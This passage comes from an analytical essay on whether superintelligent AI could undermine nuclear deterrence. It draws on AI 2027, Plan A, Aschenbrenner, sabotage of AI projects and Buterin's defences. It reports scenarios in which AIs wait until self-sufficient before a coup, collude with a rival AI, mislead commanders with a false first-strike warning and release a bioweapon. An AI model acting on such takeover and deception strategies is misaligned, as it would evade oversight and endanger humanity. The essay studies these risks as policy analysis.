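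Israel had an easier task against Iran. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), Israel prepared for the June 2025 war for more than a year, attacking Iran's best air defences after the first exchanges of 2024. Israel could learn from each round. A country that attacked Russia's air defences to prepare for a disarming strike might set off a nuclear war.

A superintelligence could run far better simulations than people can, and its owner might come to trust it after years of good advice. But leaders would still be relying on a forecast about secret systems. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine an AI telling the president with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and doubts that the president would simply believe it. She also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has argued that a defender could use AI to improve its deceptions. The attacker would then have to trust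 that its own AI had detected them.

### Minutes of warning and years of preparation

The steps must also happen almost simultaneously, because one early explosion could undo the plan even if every weapon worked. If drones sank the submarines five minutes before the first missiles reached the silos, Russia might use those minutes to fire. Suppose it launched only its 126 silo missiles, with one warhead each. A defence that let 2.1% through would miss two or three warheads on average, and the chance of at least one landing would be about 93%.

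Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version, but adds that because of treaties such as NATO's, an attacker might have to disable several countries' arsenals at once. This mainly affects an attacker of America or its allies, so the task is harder for China than for the United States.

It is difficult to surprise a rival with a build-up on the scale Aschenbrenner describes. Winter-Levy argues that danger arises when a country turns progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. Some advances would be nearly invisible, such as software that gets more out of intelligence the United States already collects. But a rival would notice an ocean full of sensors or a huge missile defence system, and could start adding warheads or decoys before the work was finished.

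An attacker therefore has to weigh secrecy against safety. The methods that are easiest to hide tend to rely on software, while missile defence, which makes a strike much safer, requires mass production in plain view. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites an official estimate of three years for America's planned Golden Dome missile defence and calls it generous. Superintelligent managers might speed up construction, but interceptors in orbit would still be visible.

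Winter-Levy expects testing, new military doctrine and political approval to take much longer than a technical breakthrough, even in a very fast takeoff. An attacker could save time by handing more of these decisions to AI, but it would then be trusting the AI with the survival of its cities.

The rival might adapt too slowly, which is the main weakness in arguments that rely on it adapting. Its government might dismiss the threat or argue about it for a year. Cheap measures such as decoys would need to be ready before the attack, and a state that didn't understand what its opponent's AI could do might prepare for the wrong threat.

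### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A rival that feared losing its deterrent could also attack the AI project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage before it succeeds, and they think this threat already restrains the leading countries.

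They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

- spying on AI developers
- secretly damaging the training of a new model, through insiders or hackers
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants by cyberattack
- bombing the data centres or power plants
- attacking or threatening targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly agree with Aschenbrenner about the stakes. They write that superintelligence could reveal submarines and mobile launchers or provide a missile defence that eliminates an enemy's ability to strike back. Like him, they give little detail about how it would do this. Unlike him, they doubt that a country could complete a national project to build superintelligence, because they think the project would be easy to see from space and vulnerable to attack, and China would not wait quietly for it to finish. Burying the data centres would make construction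 take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan because it holds even if everything he writes about superintelligent weapons is true. A rival could destroy the data centre with a missile before the AI running there has designed defences to stop it.

The threat to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project is less reliable than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. A state can recognise a nuclear explosion but may not know when a rival's AI has become dangerous. Secret sabotage may only slow a project down, as it does in *AI 2027*. Bombing would do more damage, but the target country also has nuclear weapons, which deter attacks on its data centres. A government would bomb them only if it feared a future defeat enough to risk nuclear war now.

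Timing limits the threat further. Pimpale accepts that sabotage could close the gap between two countries' AIs, but only if it comes early. Once the leader has trained sufficiently capable models, damaging the next training run won't take them away. A lagging state would have to act while the danger was still uncertain.

Sabotage could also help the leader, so in *AI 2027* the White House wants a plan to bomb Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks in the story want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. *AI 2027* treats such attacks as a serious possibility but doesn't examine whether fear of them would stop either side from racing.

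### Where outside analysts disagree

Specialists have not settled the matter. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by outside experts, discusses whether human-level AI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive power available to more people.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the best case that deterrence will probably hold. An attacker has to be almost certain of destroying or stopping every warhead, so the defender only has to keep that outcome in doubt. Many ways to do this are cheap and need no advanced AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they accept that AI might make each part of an attack easier, but they don't accept that these improvements would soon make a leader confident enough to strike.

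Pimpale argues that a large gap in AI could remove that protection. He thinks cost rather than physics has prevented a successful first strike so far. A country that uses a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile spends ten times as much as its rival. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, each new missile would instead cost ten times as much as the interceptor used to stop it. If the tenfold saving he expects arrived by the mid-2030s, the country leading in AI could pursue satellites, undersea drones and interceptors together, while its rival paid the old prices.

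These two positions differ mainly over how much more spending could achieve. Cheaper production could provide more sensors, more drones and more shots at each warhead. It would not make a full test of the plan possible, and it would help only indirectly with warheads that interceptors can't engage. Pimpale's argument is therefore stronger as a warning that the balance could shift a long way than as a prediction that a leader would feel safe enough to strike. He himself concludes only that AI "might" enable such a strike. He also points out that states may put their forces on higher alert as soon as they believe the balance is shifting, even if no one can carry out an attack yet.

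They also disagree about speed. Pimpale thinks a rival without comparable AI would struggle to keep up even over several years, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception mainly for extremely fast progress.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offers a third view, that nuclear weapons only give a country more time. The country can use that time to improve its own AI and build a more secure deterrent, but if it cannot develop or obtain advanced AI, it will eventually lose anyway.

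The essay's conclusion therefore depends on the country. America probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to build new defences and weapons. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent could slowly become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to overcome because they have fewer warheads and, in most cases, less economic independence.

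On this view, Russia is harder to disarm than China today but may be easier to defeat in the long run. China, the rival in both Aschenbrenner's argument and *AI 2027*, is more likely to keep its deterrent.

### Winning without a first strike

A country with a large lead might never need to disarm its rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the leading country could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. It might, for example, build an overwhelming conventional force around Taiwan and use propaganda to persuade Chinese leaders that fighting would be hopeless. It could also sabotage its rival's industry in hard-to-trace ways. The essay cites the Soviet Union as a precedent, because it collapsed with its nuclear arsenal intact after a long and costly arms race.

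Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for this outcome. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. Predicting subnuclear dominance requires much weaker evidence than predicting a strategic monopoly, because a state could achieve it without finding submarines or stopping missiles.

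Past attempts at coercion, however, have not gone well. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic strength of North Korea, yet cannot make it give way on issues it cares about. He thinks the outcome of disputes between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run a higher risk. The North Korean case is strong evidence against the idea that a poor nuclear state must eventually submit, and so bears directly on the essay's claim about smaller powers.

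Superintelligence might still offer things that sanctions cannot, such as much better persuasion or operations so well disguised that the victim would not know whom to threaten. The essay predicts that persuasion will work well on leaders who have no AI of their own to advise them, and less well on those who do. It also acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict which demand would push a leader too far, because that depends on the leader's pride and domestic position as well as the military balance.

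Gradual pressure is therefore most likely to succeed where, as Goldstein and Salib argue, the stakes are too low for a nuclear threat to be credible. A leader trying to bring down a nuclear-armed government would have to hide the effort or wait for the government to collapse from within.

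## What the authors have said since

The *AI 2027* team has discussed the danger of war between nuclear powers again since April 2025, and in July 2026 it published a long proposal meant partly to prevent such a war. Its statements are mainly about why a race could lead to war and how to keep either side from starting one, rather than about finding submarines or stopping missiles. Aschenbrenner made none of these statements, so they are not evidence of whether he still thinks the country leading a race could disarm its rival.

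### General caveats and particular weapons

In November 2025 the team added a note to the opening of *AI 2027*, explaining that nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The note hedges the dates but doesn't change the nuclear passages. The team's earlier statement that the story isn't a recommendation doesn't affect those passages either, since a forecaster can expect a disarming strike without wanting one.

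Lifland said on the AXRP podcast in August 2026 that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the most important points, such as timing, government involvement and whether AIs end up with goals their makers didn't intend. It then had to fill in details that it considered individually unlikely. His example was the specific goals the AIs adopt in the story, which he recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance.

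He didn't apply this to nuclear weapons, but the undersea drones look like such a detail. They appear in a footnote as one idea among several, so a reader shouldn't take the footnote as a forecast that anyone will build them. The arms race is closer to a main point.

Lifland also suspects that the story contains too few extreme events. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, even though it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. The 3% was an illustration, not an estimate for a nuclear strike. Still, Lifland's point is a reason not to read much into the fact that nobody disarms anybody in either ending.

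### A small lead that might still be decisive

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out what its six authors want the United States and China to do about superintelligence. Four of them, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, also wrote *AI 2027*. Their proposal, Plan A, is again a story, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to slow down. Announcing it on 9 July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

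The authors recommend the plan, though they do not expect governments to adopt it. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report the team's estimate that something like the plan has a 5 to 20% chance of happening. But the authors do intend to predict what effects the plan would have.

The AI 2027 team writes that they don't expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead. This narrows the case that nuclear deterrence could be defeated, because Aschenbrenner is most confident of that when the lead is a couple of years. If the team is right, the situation in which he predicts complete dominance probably won't arise.

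They still think a short lead could matter enormously. In the same introduction, they warn that a tiny group might control the world's only army of superintelligences "for some months", and that some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world. This is close to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive, and it has the same gap, because they don't explain why nuclear-armed rivals would be unable to stop the takeover. The group might rely on persuasion or on control of its own government, neither of which requires locating rivals' nuclear submarines.

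Scott Alexander makes a bolder claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which he stresses gives only his own opinion. Some of his writing went into the Plan A proposal, but he isn't one of its listed authors. He worries that uncontrolled economic growth could set off another arms race. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, he writes, America's would be nine times as big as China's after ten years and "could easily crush its rival".

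The arithmetic is correct for two economies that start out equal. But China's economy would also have grown about a thousandfold, enough to pay for far more submarines, launchers and decoys than any country has today. America would have to find or intercept nearly all of them, and a ninefold advantage in spending doesn't guarantee that. North Korea has held out against two countries with about a thousand times its economic strength. Alexander words the original claim more strongly but doesn't supply the reason it lacked.

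Lifland used similar language on AXRP. He said that governments in the race ending put AIs in charge of industry because, if they refused, another country would do it first and "wreck" them. He was summarising the plot, and the remark adds no argument about nuclear forces.

### How long nuclear weapons would hold an AI back

*AI 2027* mentions human access to nuclear weapons as one reason Agent-5 doesn't attempt a coup in December 2027. It doesn't explain when that reason would stop applying, but Lifland's account on AXRP suggests this would happen once the AIs are self-sufficient. He said they are "not in a rush" and wait until there is an extremely high probability that they could survive without people. In practice, they would need their own power stations, factories and robots.

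He was talking about survival in general, so applying his point to nuclear weapons is an inference, though a natural one. An AI with copies and factories in many places could rebuild after a nuclear attack, whereas a government that had lost its cities could not. Nuclear weapons might therefore stop restraining an AI while still restraining every government, and evidence about the AI in the story shouldn't be applied to a president deciding on a first strike.

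Kokotajlo compared AI with nuclear weapons in an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise. Rodriguez asked how America's relations with China resemble those it had with the Soviet Union when America and the Soviet Union agreed to a nonproliferation treaty. Kokotajlo saw one similarity, that a leading power restrains itself to get a deal, and two differences.

He said nuclear weapons are much less dangerous than AI to the country that owns them. An accident with one's own arsenal is extremely unlikely, whereas he thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. This weakens Aschenbrenner's "no contest" claim, which assumes that the leader's superintelligence fights for the leader, because a country could disarm its rival and then lose to its own AI.

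Kokotajlo still held this view in the most recent interview, on 27 November, when Patel (2026) spoke to him and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo said that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control, and misaligned AIs will be running things in a couple of years. Erdil saw only a 10 to 20% chance, over the next three years, of a software-driven explosion that might produce ten years of progress in six months. Their disagreement matters for deterrence because even the sceptics Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for extremely fast progress.

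The other difference concerns domestic politics. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that nobody seriously worries about a president using the nuclear arsenal to become dictator, because nuclear weapons are for use against enemy nations and "not very effective for internal political struggles". He thinks superintelligence is effective at everything, including those struggles.

He was talking about the United States, but his reasoning also fits the coup against China's government in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The remark supports the idea that AI could defeat a nuclear-armed government from the inside, but not the claim that AI could disarm one from the outside.

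### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Rodriguez and Cox list five problems that Kokotajlo expects from a race. He worries about a third world war less than about losing control of AI or a few people gaining too much power, but more than about job losses or misuse by weak actors. He calls the danger of war a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The balance of power might swing wildly toward whichever country gets superintelligence first, which gives the other a reason to fight before that happens.

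Futerman raised this danger against Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Safer-3 describes it in *AI 2027*. It depends on the lagging country still being able to do terrible damage, so Kokotajlo's warning fits a world in which nuclear deterrents still work during the race.

The July proposal is meant to remove the temptation to fight by creating what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the targets are computers instead of cities. The scheme is meant to solve a problem that the slowdown would cause, which is that countries would keep building data centres while a deal held. Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal then collapsed, they would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed, and everything would happen faster.

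His solution is to make sure any data centre built after the deal can be destroyed if the deal fails. One method is to fit each site with a kill switch that the rival country controls. Another is to put the sites in third countries within the rival's reach. Rodriguez and Cox give the example of America building in Mongolia and China building in Canada, where the other side could destroy them "bloodlessly" instead of triggering a world war.

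The choice of Mongolia and Canada makes sense because an attack on a nuclear power's home territory could start a nuclear war. If America could already strip China of its nuclear weapons, it wouldn't need Chinese data centres to be outside China before it risked bombing them. The scheme is one of the clearest signs that the team expects deterrence to keep working until superintelligence arrives.

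It also improves on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in 2025. That threat is weak against a rival that can answer with nuclear weapons. It is much easier to threaten to destroy empty buildings in a third country, under terms both sides have accepted.

Destroying computers doesn't erase what people have learned, and the plan requires companies to publish nearly all their research. If the deal broke down in 2036, both countries would have only their old computers, but much better algorithms to run on them. Kokotajlo says only that things would "kind of" return to where they were.

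Even if the attack itself killed no one, it might lead to deaths later. In the story, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a dividend from an economy run by AI. A rival that destroyed the newer data centres would destroy much of that income. The threat of such an attack would be a strong deterrent, but a government might treat an actual attack as an act of war wherever the data centres were.

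Compute destruction also requires each side to be able to find nearly all of the other's chips, whereas submarines and missile trucks deter because an enemy can't find them all. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in huge data centres and the rest can be traced through sales records. The team calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Missing 1.5% of a nuclear arsenal would be far more dangerous, because an attacker who overlooked that share of Russia's 337 submarines, launchers and silos would leave about five of them able to fire.

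Alexander doesn't expect the deal to last forever. He notes that the START nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades before Russia and America fell out over Ukraine, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two countries should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. His examples support that caution, but both agreements limited weapons or materials that the parties could produce again later, whereas an AI deal that ended after one side had secretly pulled ahead might be impossible to restore.

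### An AI with the final say over launch

Alexander's essay contains the most direct statement about nuclear command. He would give AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, meaning that they reliably want what people want. Astral Codex Ten dates this handover to around 2040. Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but if one of them tried to seize power and "launch the nukes for no reason", the AI in control of the missiles would refuse.

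The AI would restrain the government it serves rather than disarm a rival, and the missiles would stay where they are. In Alexander's vision, nuclear weapons are still dangerous enough in 2040 to need a guardian, which fits poorly with any suggestion that AI will have made them irrelevant by then. But he is describing what he hopes for, in a world that has deliberately held back superintelligence.

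His example covers only an unprovoked launch. The harder case is a leader who wants to retaliate after a real attack. If rivals believed that a benevolent AI would refuse to kill millions of people in revenge, they would have less to fear from striking first, and the second-strike force would lose much of its value even if every submarine stayed hidden. If they believed the AI would always retaliate, deterrence would be stronger than it is today. Such an AI would resemble the Soviet Dead Hand system but would be better at judging whether an attack had really happened. Two countries with trustworthy AIs might avoid the question by letting the AIs guarantee that neither would ever attack.

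Giving an AI this role also creates a single point of failure, because anyone who corrupted it would disable the whole arsenal without having to search an ocean or intercept a warhead. Agent-5 does roughly this in *AI 2027*, when commanders put it into the armed forces because they trust its advice. Alexander's proposal therefore depends on his condition that people must first be very certain, and on how reliable their methods of becoming certain are.

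### Buterin's objection about the second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (10 July 2025) that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

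Most of his argument is about the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the race ending. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling infected people immediately could cut it threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system could cut it by another third. Together these would reduce spread eighteenfold, which he says would stop even measles from spreading. Devices that continuously read the genetic material in the air could also raise the alarm before a slow-acting disease had reached everyone.

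Buterin's reasoning closely resembles the theory of nuclear deterrence, though he doesn't discuss submarines or missiles. He accepts that people would do badly in a biological war with a superintelligence, but argues that a high chance of the attack even partly failing should deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. A second-strike force deters in the same way, by making it too likely that some weapons will survive to hit back. If his filters and sensors kept some missile crews and commanders alive, the AI would have to worry about nuclear retaliation as well as the other survivors.

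He makes a similar case about hacking. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finding tool will find many flaws. Once such tools are freely available, developers will find the flaws themselves before releasing their software. He expects bugs to persist mainly in programs that nobody considers critical or whose purpose is hard to specify. A system for sending launch orders is critical and its purpose is fairly simple, so his argument applies better to nuclear command than to most software. The *AI 2027* team partly agrees, citing a paper that predicts better AI will eventually favour defenders. The danger comes early, before the defender has the tools and has replaced its old equipment.

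Buterin proposes countering AI persuasion by giving each official their own AI to check what a cleverer AI tells them. In the race ending, this might have helped the American generals who believed Agent-5's warning about a Chinese nuclear first strike. But DeepCent-2, the second-strongest AI in the story, colludes with Agent-5, so a second opinion from it would not have protected them. Buterin allows for this by making his defences conditional on the leading AI not controlling all local security forces, but in the story that condition fails well before 2030.

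Lifland's remarks on AXRP a year later point to the same weakness, although he was describing the plot, not answering Buterin. He called the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. The bioweapon was just the method the team chose to write down. On this view, better air filters would make the AI pick another method. This argument works only if people have already handed over control, and Buterin mainly hopes they won't.

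In a question session on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader asked why the team expects computing power to grow by only about 2.25 times a year while production of robots and weapons grows rapidly in 2028. Another reader answered that making chips depends on years of trial and error and on unwritten skills. The first reader replied that the same should be true of weapons. If it is, interceptors and undersea drones would arrive later than in the story, but so would many of Buterin's defences.

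Buterin's criticism applies less to Aschenbrenner, who predicts complete dominance when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic in that situation. He concludes that governments should prevent such a gap by spreading AI widely, and that racing to beat China makes the world less safe. The *AI 2027* team now recommends something similar in Plan A, which would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders before anyone builds superintelligence, so that no country gets the lead that a disarming strike would require.
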